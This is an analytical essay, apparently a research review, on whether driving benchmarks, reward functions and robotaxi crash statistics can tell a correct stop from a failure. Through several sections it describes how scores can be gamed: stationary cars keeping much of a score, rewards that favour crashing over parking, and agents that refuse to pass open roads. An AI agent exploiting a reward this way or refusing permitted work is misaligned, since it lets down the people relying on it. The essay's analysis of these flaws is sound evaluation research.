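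Version 2 adds measures of lane keeping and a second kind of comfort, which a motionless car can satisfy. According to *SparseDriveV2* (2026), progress now has a weight of 5 out of 16, so a car that doesn't move can keep up to 11/16, or 69%, of the average. Each added measure may be useful, but together they reduced progress's share of the average from 42% to 31%.

NAVSIM's published baseline keeps a constant speed and heading. It scores 79% on the unfiltered recordings, where human drivers score 91%, and 20.6% on the standard test set, where they score 94.8%. The drop is partly by design, because the organisers removed scenes in which this baseline scored above 80%. Under this baseline, a car that starts stationary stays stationary, so the filter also removes most scenes in which waiting was the right plan.

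A motionless car would lose more on the remaining scenes, but the 58% it could score is still far above the constant-speed baseline and not far below the 65.6% of a network given only the car's own motion and a navigation instruction. Real driving systems score about 84%, so NAVSIM does distinguish them from a parked car. NAVSIM does not penalise low progress if the rule-based planner could have moved less than 5 metres, so a necessary stop need not lower the score.

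An agent's progress score on NAVSIM helps predict its performance on longer drives. Wang and colleagues compared eight agents tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the Bench2Drive driving score, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. NAVSIM's full score had a correlation of 0.90, as did a simpler product of the collision gate, the road gate and progress. A motionless car would score zero under that product. The comparison is rough with only eight agents, but it gives no sign that averaging in comfort and time to collision improves the prediction.

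Wang and colleagues also conclude that overcautious agents do worse on Bench2Drive because of penalties for slow driving and timeouts. Their main example is SafeDrive, which ranks third of eight on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. This example is weak because they use Bench2Drive's own protocol, whose driving score has no slow-driving penalty. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM (84.3) than two of the agents that overtook it in the ranking, VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8), so its lower rank probably has another cause.

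### Multiplying route, safety and efficiency

DriveHierarchy tests vision-language models, AI systems that process images and text, in 100 simulated situations. Its score is the percentage of the route covered, multiplied by a safety factor and an efficiency factor. It penalises collisions far more than CARLA does. Hitting a vehicle reduces the score by 80%, and hitting a pedestrian reduces it to zero. Getting blocked or running out of time reduces the score by 30%, whereas CARLA has no penalty for getting blocked.

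This makes stopping less attractive. An agent that has driven 90% of the route without an infraction can stop and score at most 63. If it continues, it scores up to 100 if it finishes or about 18 if it hits a vehicle, since a collision ends the run. Stopping gives the higher expected score only if the collision risk is above 45%, compared with about 25% under CARLA's formulas. The same penalty applies to an agent that had a good reason to wait.

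The efficiency factor adds little to the penalty for standing still. One part compares the distance travelled with the length of the route and penalises only detours, so a car that stops early gets full marks for distance. The other part penalises slow runs, but it makes up only 30% of the factor. The organisers also instruct the models not to "crawl or wait without a concrete safety or rule-based reason".

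A low score is hard to interpret because it is the product of three terms. The best of the 15 models averaged 12.6 out of 100, and nine scored below 2. A model can score this badly by barely moving or by driving a fair distance and crashing. The evaluation program records the three terms separately, but the published comparison lists only their product.

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses DriveArena's score, which multiplies route completion by NAVSIM's version 1 score averaged over the drive. It rates computer-generated driving worlds by how well a fixed agent drives in them, so a low score may be caused by the world rather than the agent. The agent covered between 7% and 14% of its routes, and the combined scores were between 4.8 and 10.6. Dividing the combined scores by route completion gives an average driving quality of 70% to 78%. That figure covers only the short stretches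 before the runs ended, often in a collision or off the road, so on its own it would wrongly suggest adequate driving.

In DriveArena, a collision ends the run without a separate penalty. A car that crashes halfway and one that stops there safely both keep roughly half their score, so an agent gains little by stopping before a hazard. The score can even favour the crash. If the stopped car stands on a clear road until time runs out, each further moment scores at most 58%, which can lower its average, whereas the crashed car's average covers only the time up to the collision.

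## Can a driving score tell a correct stop from a failure?

A driving score alone is not enough to distinguish a correct stop from a failure. If one car stops at a closed road and another stops at the same spot because its software failed, both have covered the same distance with the same infractions, so they get the same score. Rewarding progress, through route completion or a minimum-progress gate, discourages breakdowns but also penalises correct stops. To distinguish the two, an evaluator has to know whether the car could have continued.

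Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, built tests in CARLA for which they know whether the car should stop. They ran seven agents through seven families of scenarios, each of which varies one measured factor, such as the width of a corridor or the time between oncoming cars. They label each variant as one to pass or one to stop at, based on measurements of the scene rather than on whether the expert PDM-Lite gets through, because in one family PDM-Lite hit the obstacle every time although there was room to pass.

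### A corridor between two parked cars

In the central experiment, two cars are parked on opposite shoulders with a corridor between them. The researchers ran every agent at 12 corridor widths, from 3.64 metres to fully closed, with three traffic seeds (the numbers that initialise the simulator's random traffic) at each width. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, but the researchers count a corridor as passable only if it is at least 2.30 metres wide, to leave room for mirrors and a safety margin. Eight of the widths are therefore passable and four, from 2.07 metres down to zero, are blocked.

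Two of the agents, BridgeDrive and HiP-AD, have not appeared in earlier comparisons. BridgeDrive plans its path with a diffusion model, a network that refines a rough path step by step. HiP-AD drives from six cameras.

| Agent | Driving score, passable widths | Driving score, blocked widths | Stopped (of 12 blocked runs) | Hit a parked car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 75.5 | 52.2 | 0 | 12 |
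| PlanT 2.0 | 86.7 | 44.0 | 3 | 6 |
| TF++ | 78.1 | 40.6 | 12 | 0 |
| HiP-AD | 87.7 | 39.2 | 11 | 1 |
| TFv6 | 76.9 | 39.1 | 12 | 0 |
| PDM-Lite (expert) | 69.9 | 37.8 | 12 | 0 |
| BridgeDrive | 76.0 | 36.1 | 0 | 12 |

SimLingo hit a parked car in every blocked run, yet it has the highest score on the blocked widths, at least 11 points above the three agents that always stopped. Its high score there raises its average over all 12 widths to 67.8, ahead of TF++ (65.6) and TFv6 (64.3), although both beat it on the passable widths. If SimLingo had stopped at the blocked widths and scored 39 there, its average would be 63.3, the lowest of the three.

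The driving score does not consistently favour agents that force their way through. BridgeDrive hit a car in every blocked run, and in this family it pushed a parked car as far as 55 metres, but it scores lower than every agent that stopped.

The number of collisions probably explains the difference. A car that stops without an infraction scores the percentage of the route it has covered, so scores near 39 suggest that the corridor is about two fifths of the way along the route. Under the Leaderboard 2.0 factors, a car that pushes through and finishes scores 60 if it hits one vehicle and 36 if it hits two, so a correct stop scores between the two. SimLingo's average is close to what a car would get if it mostly hit one vehicle per run, and BridgeDrive's is close to what it would get if it mostly hit two.

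If this is right, the score depends more on where the obstacle is than on whether the car could have passed it. Stopping scores higher than one collision only if the obstacle is more than 60% of the way along the route. At 40%, ramming through a closed corridor scores higher than stopping, whereas in the earlier example of an agent that had driven 90% of its route cleanly, stopping scored higher even though the road was still open. The 2.1 formula rewards ramming slightly more, giving a car that hits two vehicles and finishes 42 points instead of 36.

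Harsher penalties can rank a correct stop above a collision. In *DriveHierarchy*, a car that stops at a blockage 40% of the way along the route scores up to 28 points after the penalty for getting blocked, while a car that hits a vehicle scores at most 20, even if it finishes the route. The collision could score higher only if the blockage came in roughly the first 29% of the route. But a car that stops at the same place for no reason also scores up to 28 points.

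### Commitment, competence and decision accuracy

Bulat and colleagues replace the single score with two curves. Commitment is the probability that an agent attempts the passage at a given width $x$. Competence is the probability that it gets through without touching anything:

$$P_{\text{go}}(x) = \Pr[\text{attempt} \mid x], \qquad P_{\text{clean}}(x) = \Pr[\text{clean pass} \mid x]$$

The researchers estimate the width at which each curve crosses one half. The expert starts to attempt the corridor and to pass it cleanly at the same width, about 3.14 metres. TFv6 starts to attempt it at 2.82 metres and passes cleanly from 2.84. HiP-AD starts to attempt it at 2.19 metres but passes cleanly only from 2.51, so between those widths it usually tries and usually scrapes a car. SimLingo and BridgeDrive attempt every width, including the closed corridor, but pass cleanly only from 3.38 and 2.90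 metres respectively. A developer can use these numbers to see whether an agent needs better steering or better judgement about when to stop.

The curves describe what an agent does. To measure whether it was right, the researchers use the labels and define decision accuracy as

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr[\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}] + \Pr[\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked}]\Big)$$

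The score gives passable and blocked variants equal weight, regardless of how many there are of each. An agent that always stops gets every blocked variant right and every passable one wrong, so it scores ½(0 + 1) = 0.5. An agent that never stops can score at most 0.5, and only if it passes every open corridor cleanly. If the researchers had counted correct runs instead, an agent that always drove on could have scored 67% in the corridor, because two thirds of the widths are passable.

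This design distinguishes good judgement from a breakdown by comparing runs at open and closed corridor widths. A single stop at a closed corridor gives little evidence of why the car stopped. A car with broken software would also stop at the open widths and lose the credit it gained at the closed ones.

Two other families also include cases where the agent should stop. In both, the agent has to turn left across oncoming traffic. The researchers vary the speed of the traffic in one family and its spacing in the other. They measure the actual gaps between cars and count a gap as usable if it is at least as long as the time the car needs to cross from a standstill, about 2 seconds, plus a half-second margin. If only a car that was already moving could have crossed, they count the gap as conditional and exclude it from the accuracy calculation. If the gap is even shorter, the agent should wait.

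The table averages both measures over the three families. It lists three separately trained versions of PlanT 2.0.

| Agent | Decision accuracy (95% interval) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (expert) | 0.74 (0.67–0.81) | 79.8 |
| TFv6 | 0.60 (0.53–0.68) | 75.5 |
| PlanT 2.0, version 1 | 0.56 (0.50–0.61) | 72.6 |
| PlanT 2.0, version 3 | 0.50 (0.50–0.50) | 71.4 |
| TF++ | 0.49 (0.41–0.57) | 59.5 |
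| PlanT 2.0, version 2 | 0.47 (0.42–0.50) | 70.4 |
| HiP-AD | 0.44 (0.39–0.49) | 70.4 |
| SimLingo | 0.28 (0.19–0.36) | 63.0 |
| BridgeDrive | 0.26 (0.18–0.35) | 71.8 |

Driving score and decision accuracy agree on the first three places, and their rank correlation over all nine rows is about 0.65. They differ most on BridgeDrive, which is fourth by driving score and last by decision accuracy, and TF++, which is last by driving score and fifth by decision accuracy. BridgeDrive passed cleanly in only 21 of the 40 runs with a passable width or a usable gap. It never stopped at a blocked corridor, and it waited at only 3 of the 29 gaps that were too short.

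TF++'s lower overall driving score comes mostly from the left turns, not from its correct stops in the corridor. In the corridor family it scored higher than BridgeDrive, 65.6 against 62.7. The averages imply that BridgeDrive scored about 76 on the left turns and TF++ about 56, where TF++ did not wait at any short gap. TFv6 illustrates the problem better. It stopped at every blocked width and BridgeDrive stopped at none, yet their driving scores for the corridor family differ by only 1.6 points.

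All the learned agents handled moving traffic badly. TFv6 waited at 6 of the 29 short gaps, and every other learned agent except BridgeDrive waited at none. Even the expert waited at only 13. An agent that stops reliably for parked cars may therefore still turn into oncoming traffic. TFv6's overall accuracy of 0.60 is only slightly better than that of a car that never moves.

### Refusing an open road

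Some agents also stopped when they could have continued. TFv6 stopped in 8 of its 24 passable corridor runs. The expert usually stopped when the corridor was narrower than about 3.1 metres, although the car is only 1.84 metres wide. The expert also had the lowest driving score on the passable widths.

In another family, a vending machine and two waste bins stand at the edge of an otherwise open road. TF++, SimLingo and the expert passed cleanly every time, but TFv6 did not proceed in 20 of 36 runs. This happened even when nothing protruded into its lane, and TFv6 passed cleanly in all three runs only when the objects protruded furthest. Bulat and colleagues suggest that TFv6 reacts to the clutter itself. A further test, with about 8 metres of free road beside a single object, weakly supports this. TFv6 passed 12 kinds of object every time but did not proceed in two of three runs each for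 a vending machine and a plastic chair. Some of its correct stops in the corridor could also be reactions to the scene's appearance that happened to match the label.

In the family with only the vending machine, TF++ often made the opposite mistake and stopped when it had room to pass. The machine always left a gap of at least 2.32 metres, just enough by the researchers' rule. TF++ refused to pass in 25 of 36 runs, passed cleanly in 8 and hit the machine in 3. The expert, TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo each hit it in all 36. The expert's driving score was 63.5, compared with 50.8 for TF++, so here too contact scored higher than stopping, though neither was the right response.

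The average decision accuracy excludes these three families because they contain no variant in which stopping is correct. TFv6's accuracy of 0.60 therefore leaves out its 20 refusals beside the bins, and TF++'s accuracy leaves out its 25 refusals beside the vending machine.

Decision accuracy also counts a refusal to proceed on a passable road as wrong. Bulat and colleagues count a pass with contact as wrong because an agent that cannot complete a passage should not attempt it. But on such a road, an agent that recognises its limits and always stops scores lower than one that hits a parked car nine times out of ten and gets through once.

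The two halves of the formula are therefore more informative than their average, as results for a warehouse robot show. The researchers used the same method, in a different simulator, on X-Mobility, a navigation system that had to drive through narrow gaps between stacked goods. They then trained it further on demonstrations from two of the three warehouse families. Its average decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50, but although it had learned to drive through gaps, it no longer stopped at blocked ones in any family. In the third family, which it had not trained on, its clean passes rose from 11 of 35 to all 35, while its stops at blocked gaps fell from 15 of 15 to none, and all 15 of those attempts ended in contact. It also never used the adjacent open aisle, which would have been better than either waiting or hitting the goods.

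### How reliable are these results?

Each agent has only 12 blocked runs in the corridor, with three seeds per width. An agent that stopped in all 12 could still have a true failure rate of up to about a fifth. The uncertainty intervals of agents ranked next to each other often overlap, including those of TFv6 and the expert. More runs would narrow the intervals, but evaluating all seven agents already takes about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

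The simulator is also not repeatable. Bulat and colleagues ran the same width and seed five times, twice with exactly the same command, and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. The lower score is 0.60 times the higher one, and 0.60 is the factor Leaderboard 2.0 applies for hitting a vehicle, so the two outcomes probably differ by one extra collision. That difference is enough to move a car that forces its way through from well above the score for a correct stop to below it.

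This noise is unlikely to explain SimLingo's lead. If each of its runs scored either about 54 or about 32, an average over 12 runs would typically be off by no more than 3 points, and SimLingo's lead over the agents that always stopped is more than 11 points. A more serious limitation is that all 12 runs come from one scene on one route. They show that a driving score can rank a collision above a correct stop, but not how often this happens on ordinary benchmark routes, most of which are designed to be passable.

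The labels also depend on where the rules set their thresholds. One version of PlanT 2.0 drove three times without contact through a 2.07-metre corridor, which is 23 centimetres wider than the car. Bulat and colleagues excluded those runs because the rules count that width as blocked. They also tested counting it as passable and, separately, varying the half-second margin for oncoming traffic between 0 and 1 second. The expert stayed first (0.70 to 0.83) and TFv6 second (0.58 to 0.64), with SimLingo and BridgeDrive at the bottom (0.22 to 0.33), but the agents in the middle changed places. The conclusion that BridgeDrive decides badly is therefore much firmer than any ranking of TF++ against HiP-AD.

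An agent's results in one family do not predict its results in another. SimLingo needed a wider corridor than any other agent between parked cars, but between a vending machine and street barriers it passed cleanly through a narrower corridor than any other agent did, 2.44 metres. Clean passes can also leave little room. Between the barriers, 15 of the 42 clean passes by TFv6, TF++ and BridgeDrive came within 13 centimetres of a barrier, and these runs still had driving scores of 86 to 97.

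*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tests agents only in critical situations that a safe policy could handle, so any incident counts as the agent's failure. This shows that a crash was avoidable, but does not by itself show that a stop was necessary. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a benchmark built from recorded drives that accepts only the human driver's path. At a fork where the driver bore right, a model that kept to its lane got a lower score than its driving deserved. A label of "pass" or "stop" could be unfair in the same way when a careful driver might do either.

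### Do reward functions prefer a crash to a parked car?

Researchers who train driving agents by trial and error must decide how to value stopping before they evaluate the agents. They choose a reward function, which gives the agent points at each moment of training, and the agent learns whatever behaviour earns the most points. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for reward functions, two of which concern the choice between driving and standing still.

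Knox and colleagues tested whether reward functions for driving rank trips the way people would. They imagined three trips in which one car arrives safely, one stays parked, and one drives well until it crashes halfway. They presume that anyone with a stake would rank the trips in that order. They reviewed 19 publications on driving, studied ten closely and found enough detail in nine to estimate the total reward for each trip. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total reward than the parked car.

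One of the seven is the reward function from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA. It gives one point per metre of progress towards the goal, with small adjustments for speed, collision damage and leaving the lane. On a 1 km trip, the car that arrives earns 1,003 points, the car that crashes halfway earns 501 and the parked car earns 0. Knox and colleagues calculate that the damage takes only 0.00002 points off the crashed car's score. That is hard to reconcile with Dosovitskiy and colleagues' suggestion that a large penalty had taught their agent to avoid pedestrians. Knox and colleagues assume a damage scale from 0 to 1. A larger scale would increase the penalty, but the penalty would have to exceed 500 points for the crashed car to score below the parked one.

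The second check asks what collision rate a reward function would accept. Suppose a car arrives with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. At the indifference point, driving earns the same on average as staying parked:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a trip. If $p$ is higher than this, the reward function favours driving. The check is informative only for functions that pass the first one, because a function that prefers the crash will favour driving at any collision rate.

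The two functions that passed come from an agent that learned to cross intersections and from LeTS-Drive, an agent for driving through crowds. The intersection agent loses 10 points for a collision, gains 1 for arriving and loses 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Arriving earns 0.8 points in total, staying parked until the 20-second limit earns −1 and crashing earns −10.1. The indifference point is therefore

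$$p = \frac{-1 - (-10.1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = 0.83$$

or about five safe crossings for each crash. The table gives the results for all three reward functions. For comparison, it also applies the same checks to CARLA's driving score under the 2.0 factors, assuming that the crashed car hits another vehicle and gets stuck.

| Reward or score | Arrives | Stays parked | Crashes halfway | Safe trips required per crash |
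|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA reward, 2017 | 1,003 | 0 | 501 | none |
| Intersection agent | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 5 |
| LeTS-Drive | −31 | −120 | −2,342 | 25 |
| CARLA driving score | 100 | 0 | 30 | none |

(Knox and colleagues print −516 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but their indifference point follows from −2,342, which is also what the reward formula gives.)

LeTS-Drive has the strictest function of the nine. Its trips are only 40 metres long, so 25 safe trips per crash amount to about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues compared the nine functions with estimates for human drivers and found that none required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest, an agent could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still be acceptable. The comparison is rough, because the human figures count only collisions reported to the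 police and one of the nine functions was for a racing game, but these problems are small next to a factor of 2,000.

The checks are less conclusive about cars that stop partway through a trip. The parked car in the example never left its parking space, but a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a crash. Knox and colleagues raise a related problem with progress rewards. Suppose one car always stops exactly halfway, while another completes half its trips and does not start the rest. A reward proportional to distance would give both cars equal credit, as would the CARLA driving score. Knox and colleagues write that they would prefer the second car for their own commutes.

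One argument for keeping collision penalties low is that an agent crashes often early in training, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers could begin with an agent that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. They had not tested either solution on a driving agent.

### Later reward functions

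Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the problem had persisted. They describe a car blocked by a static obstacle. If the reward function penalizes the car for every moment without progress, a long enough wait lowers the total reward more than a crash would. The intersection agent's function passes the preference check only because of its time limit. Without one, waiting would score worse than crashing after about 200 seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues found no method for validating a driving reward other than the eight checks, which researchers must do by hand.

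Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, including Knox, turned the preference check into a graded measure in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). A person and the reward function each rank the same set of trips, and the measure compares the two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if they agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The 2017 CARLA reward gets two of the three pairs right (arriving above parking and arriving above crashing) and one wrong, for a value of 0.33. In a study with 11 practitioners, the measure helped them choose reward functions that trained successful agents. The task was a simple test problem about hunger and thirst, so the benefit for driving is unproven.

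Newer driving rewards still give mixed results on Knox and colleagues' checks. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains agents in simulated traffic with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision. A parked car earns 0 and a car that crashes without arriving earns −0.75, so the reward passes the preference check. Its indifference point is lenient, since three safe trips offset four crashes. But a collision doesn't end the run in this simulator, so a car that hits something once and still arrives earns 0.25, more than the parked car. In a closed corridor, this reward would favour pushing through, as SimLingo did.

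*CaRL* avoids that problem. Its reward is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for minor faults such as speeding. A collision ends the run and subtracts one point. A car that crashes halfway therefore earns 49 points and a parked car earns 0, so the function fails the preference check. Yet the trained agent had fewer collisions with vehicles and pedestrians than the other learned planners in its comparison, probably because an agent that crashes loses all the points it could have earned on the rest of the route. A reward function that fails the check therefore won't necessarily produce a reckless driver on open roads.

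A blocked road is different because the car has no further points to lose by stopping. If the obstacle is halfway along, a car that stops keeps 50 points and one that hits the obstacle keeps 49. Stopping scores higher, but by so little that the car does better to attempt the passage if it has more than a 2% chance of getting through and finishing. *CaRL* keeps the penalty low because, as Knox and colleagues discuss, a larger one could discourage the agent, early in training, from starting to drive.

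Rewarding an agent for stopping can also teach it to wait when it should drive. The same paper examines an older agent, Roach, whose reward function gives points for driving at a desired speed. At a red light that speed is zero, so a stationary car collects points while the light stays red. Some agents trained this way learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. Most eventually unlearned this, but they still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

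*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driking* (2026) rewards stopping only when a passenger has ordered it. After such an order, the agent gets 2 points for standing still, 0 while braking, and −50 if it keeps its speed or accelerates. Like the labels in the corridor test, the passenger's command determines when a stop counts as correct.

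## Do road statistics for driverless cars have the same fault?

Crash rates for driverless cars partly share the same fault, because a car that halts in traffic seldom adds a crash to the count, even if it blocks an ambulance. But stoppages are very unlikely to explain why the best-documented crash rates are so far below those of human drivers. The largest set of figures covers more than 200 million miles. To produce a gap that large over that distance, the cars would have had to abandon an implausible number of trips, each just before an unusually dangerous stretch of road.

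### What a crash rate per mile contains

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes the most detailed figures. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
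|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |

The figure in the top row is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. Even allowing for chance, the true reduction is very unlikely to be below 80%.

The numerator is a count of crashes from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. A crash counts no matter who caused it. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because the police data used for the human figures also omit such vehicles.

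Waymo divides its crashes by the distance its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, leaving out freeways. Crash rates differ between districts of a city, so Waymo weights each district by how much its cars drive there. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 and Waymo's reduction about 73%.

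Under these rules, a stopped car contributes the following:

| Event | Crashes counted | Miles counted |
|---|---|---|
| The car halts in a traffic lane and nothing hits it | 0 | none while it stands |
| It halts and another driver runs into it, injuring someone | 1 | none while it stands |
| It halts and two other vehicles collide while avoiding it | 0 | none while it stands |
| It blocks an ambulance | 0 | none while it stands |
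| It drives on after advice from remote staff | 0 | all further miles |
| An employee gets in and drives it away | 0, even if the employee crashes | none |

When a driverless car stops partway through a trip, it misses both the remaining distance and any crashes it might have had there. As with infractions per kilometre in CARLA, stopping lowers the crash rate per mile only if the skipped road is more dangerous than the road already driven. Waymo also pools all its miles, so very short trips don't distort the rate.

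*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, made the same kind of comparison over 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study's main results were 85% fewer serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has checked the claim independently. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined 736 crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 159 for crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

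The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The periods differ, and the IIHS figure includes crashes that injured nobody. Waymo also weights the human rate by district, which probably raises it, since its cars drive most where customers want rides. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% above that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

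For other companies, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes in the same data and Zoox had 10, but IIHS could not get their mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage.

### Cars stopped in traffic

The best-known stoppages happened in San Francisco, where driverless cars obstructed emergency services in 2022 and 2023, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets during a power cut in December 2025.

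On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked San Francisco traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). One car drove over a lit firework and caught fire (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026). Crash rates don't include the hours of blocked traffic.

The same month, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes cars that blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, drove into active emergency scenes, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Some of these cars should have stopped but didn't. Morrison called the inability to respond properly "a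 functional insufficiency", according to Carrier Management (2026), and told developers to fix it immediately.

NHTSA cites "multiple instances" but gives no total, so we can't tell how often this happens per mile or whether human drivers do it less. Reports of stoppages would increase as fleets grow even if the cars did not get worse. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo was in 15 US cities by August and that its cars still met situations they had no script for. A CNN investigation, which Maxwell summarised in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026), found that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while disrupting emergency responses.

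One reply is that stopping is a safety feature. A car whose sensors fail should stop rather than keep driving without them, and regulators expect it to. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines a "minimal risk condition" in its testing rules, *Order to Adopt*, as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". Before a company can run a commercial service, the DMV also requires it to describe how a failing car would come to a controlled stop and, where practicable, move out of the traffic lanes.

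The reply is right but incomplete. Counting every halt as a failure would repeat the mistake of scores that penalize a car for stopping at a closed road. But the definition concerns the risk of a crash, and a stationary car can do harm without one. Stopping may be safe for one car but unsafe when dozens stop at once, as can happen in a power cut. And a car that runs out of charge in a queue has failed, since its operator could have sent it to a charger earlier.

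### Could stoppages explain the low crash rate?

Suppose that Waymo's cars are really no safer than human drivers and that their low injury rate comes entirely from trips they abandoned. Let $f$ be the share of the intended miles that they skipped, and $b$ the human injury rate. Waymo's measured rate is $0.18b$, so the rate on the skipped miles would have to satisfy

$$b = (1-f)\times 0.18\,b + f\,r_{\text{skipped}}$$

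The table solves this for three values of $f$. For comparison, human drivers have one injury crash about every 256,000 miles.

| Share of miles skipped | Danger of the skipped miles, relative to average | Miles per injury crash on them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 times | 31,000 |
| 1% | 82 times | 3,100 |
| 0.1% | 820 times | 310 |

None of these rows is believable. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that scale, skipping 1% of the intended distance would mean about 40,000 undriven miles a week. If each stoppage cut four miles from a trip, there would be 10,000 stoppages a week, and people in San Francisco would have noticed. All of those stoppages would also have to come just before roads about 80 times as dangerous as usual.

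The kinds of crash that Waymo avoids also count against the explanation. These are the injury crashes over the 220.6 million miles, with the number that human drivers would have had:

| Type of injury crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
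| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |

Intersection crashes account for nearly half of the total reduction, and no car can cover millions of miles in a city without crossing intersections. Front-to-rear crashes fell least. They make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Unexpected stops may have added some of these crashes to Waymo's count, because a car that halts in a lane can be hit by the driver behind. This is only a guess, since the category also includes crashes in which the Waymo car hits the vehicle ahead, and even a careful driver has little control over being hit from behind.

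Brief halts are harder to rule out as an explanation for the lower crash rate. A car might stop at a difficult spot, wait for advice from remote staff and then continue, covering the same distance. The gap between Waymo and human drivers is 3.2 injury crashes per million miles. If each halt avoided a situation with a 1-in-1,000 chance of injuring someone, 3,200 halts per million miles, or about one every 310 miles, would account for the gap. That is perhaps conceivable. But the car would still have driven the dangerous stretch safely, so the lower crash rate would be a real improvement in safety, even if remote staff deserved part of the credit. The rate would be misleading only if an employee took the wheel for that stretch.

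I'd give more weight to withdrawal by a whole fleet.

A company can suspend its service in a storm, but the human benchmark includes everyone who drove through it. Waymo matches its benchmark by location but not by time of day, because the state mileage figures are annual averages. Suppose a fleet stays off the road in conditions that make up 5% of human driving and have three times the crash rate of the rest. The human benchmark is then about 10% too high for the conditions the fleet drives in. Correcting for this would reduce Waymo's 82% advantage to 80%. The correction has a larger effect on smaller advantages, and would reduce the 35% that IIHS found in San Francisco to below 30%.

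### When withdrawal is the counted event

California used to collect a figure with the opposite bias. Companies testing cars there had to report every disengagement, meaning every time the car left autonomous mode. Under the old rule, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, the annual report had to include who initiated each disengagement (the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and how many miles each car had driven each month.

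Giving up early lowers an agent's infraction count but raises its disengagement count, so counting disengagements discourages people from intervening. Suppose two companies test identical software for 10,000 miles, and each company's cars meet 20 doubtful situations. One company tells its drivers to take over every time and reports 20 disengagements. The other tells them to wait until the car is plainly making a mistake and reports 5. The second company's software looks four times as good because its drivers took more risks. Both companies could also improve their figures by testing on empty roads, which lowers crash rates too.

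California's DMV abolished disengagement reports in the rules it adopted in April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included routine and precautionary interventions. Companies and other interested parties had argued for a narrower measure, saying that the old one led to burdensome overreporting of events unrelated to safety.

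The old count of takeovers penalised caution. Under the California DMV's new rules, a company reports a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, which means a malfunction that keeps the software from driving reliably. The rules therefore leave out precautionary takeovers, which also show how often test drivers distrust the software. The DMV closes one loophole by requiring companies to report a failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. But someone at the company still has to decide whether the driver was responding to a failure or just being cautious.

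### Who has to report a stopped car?

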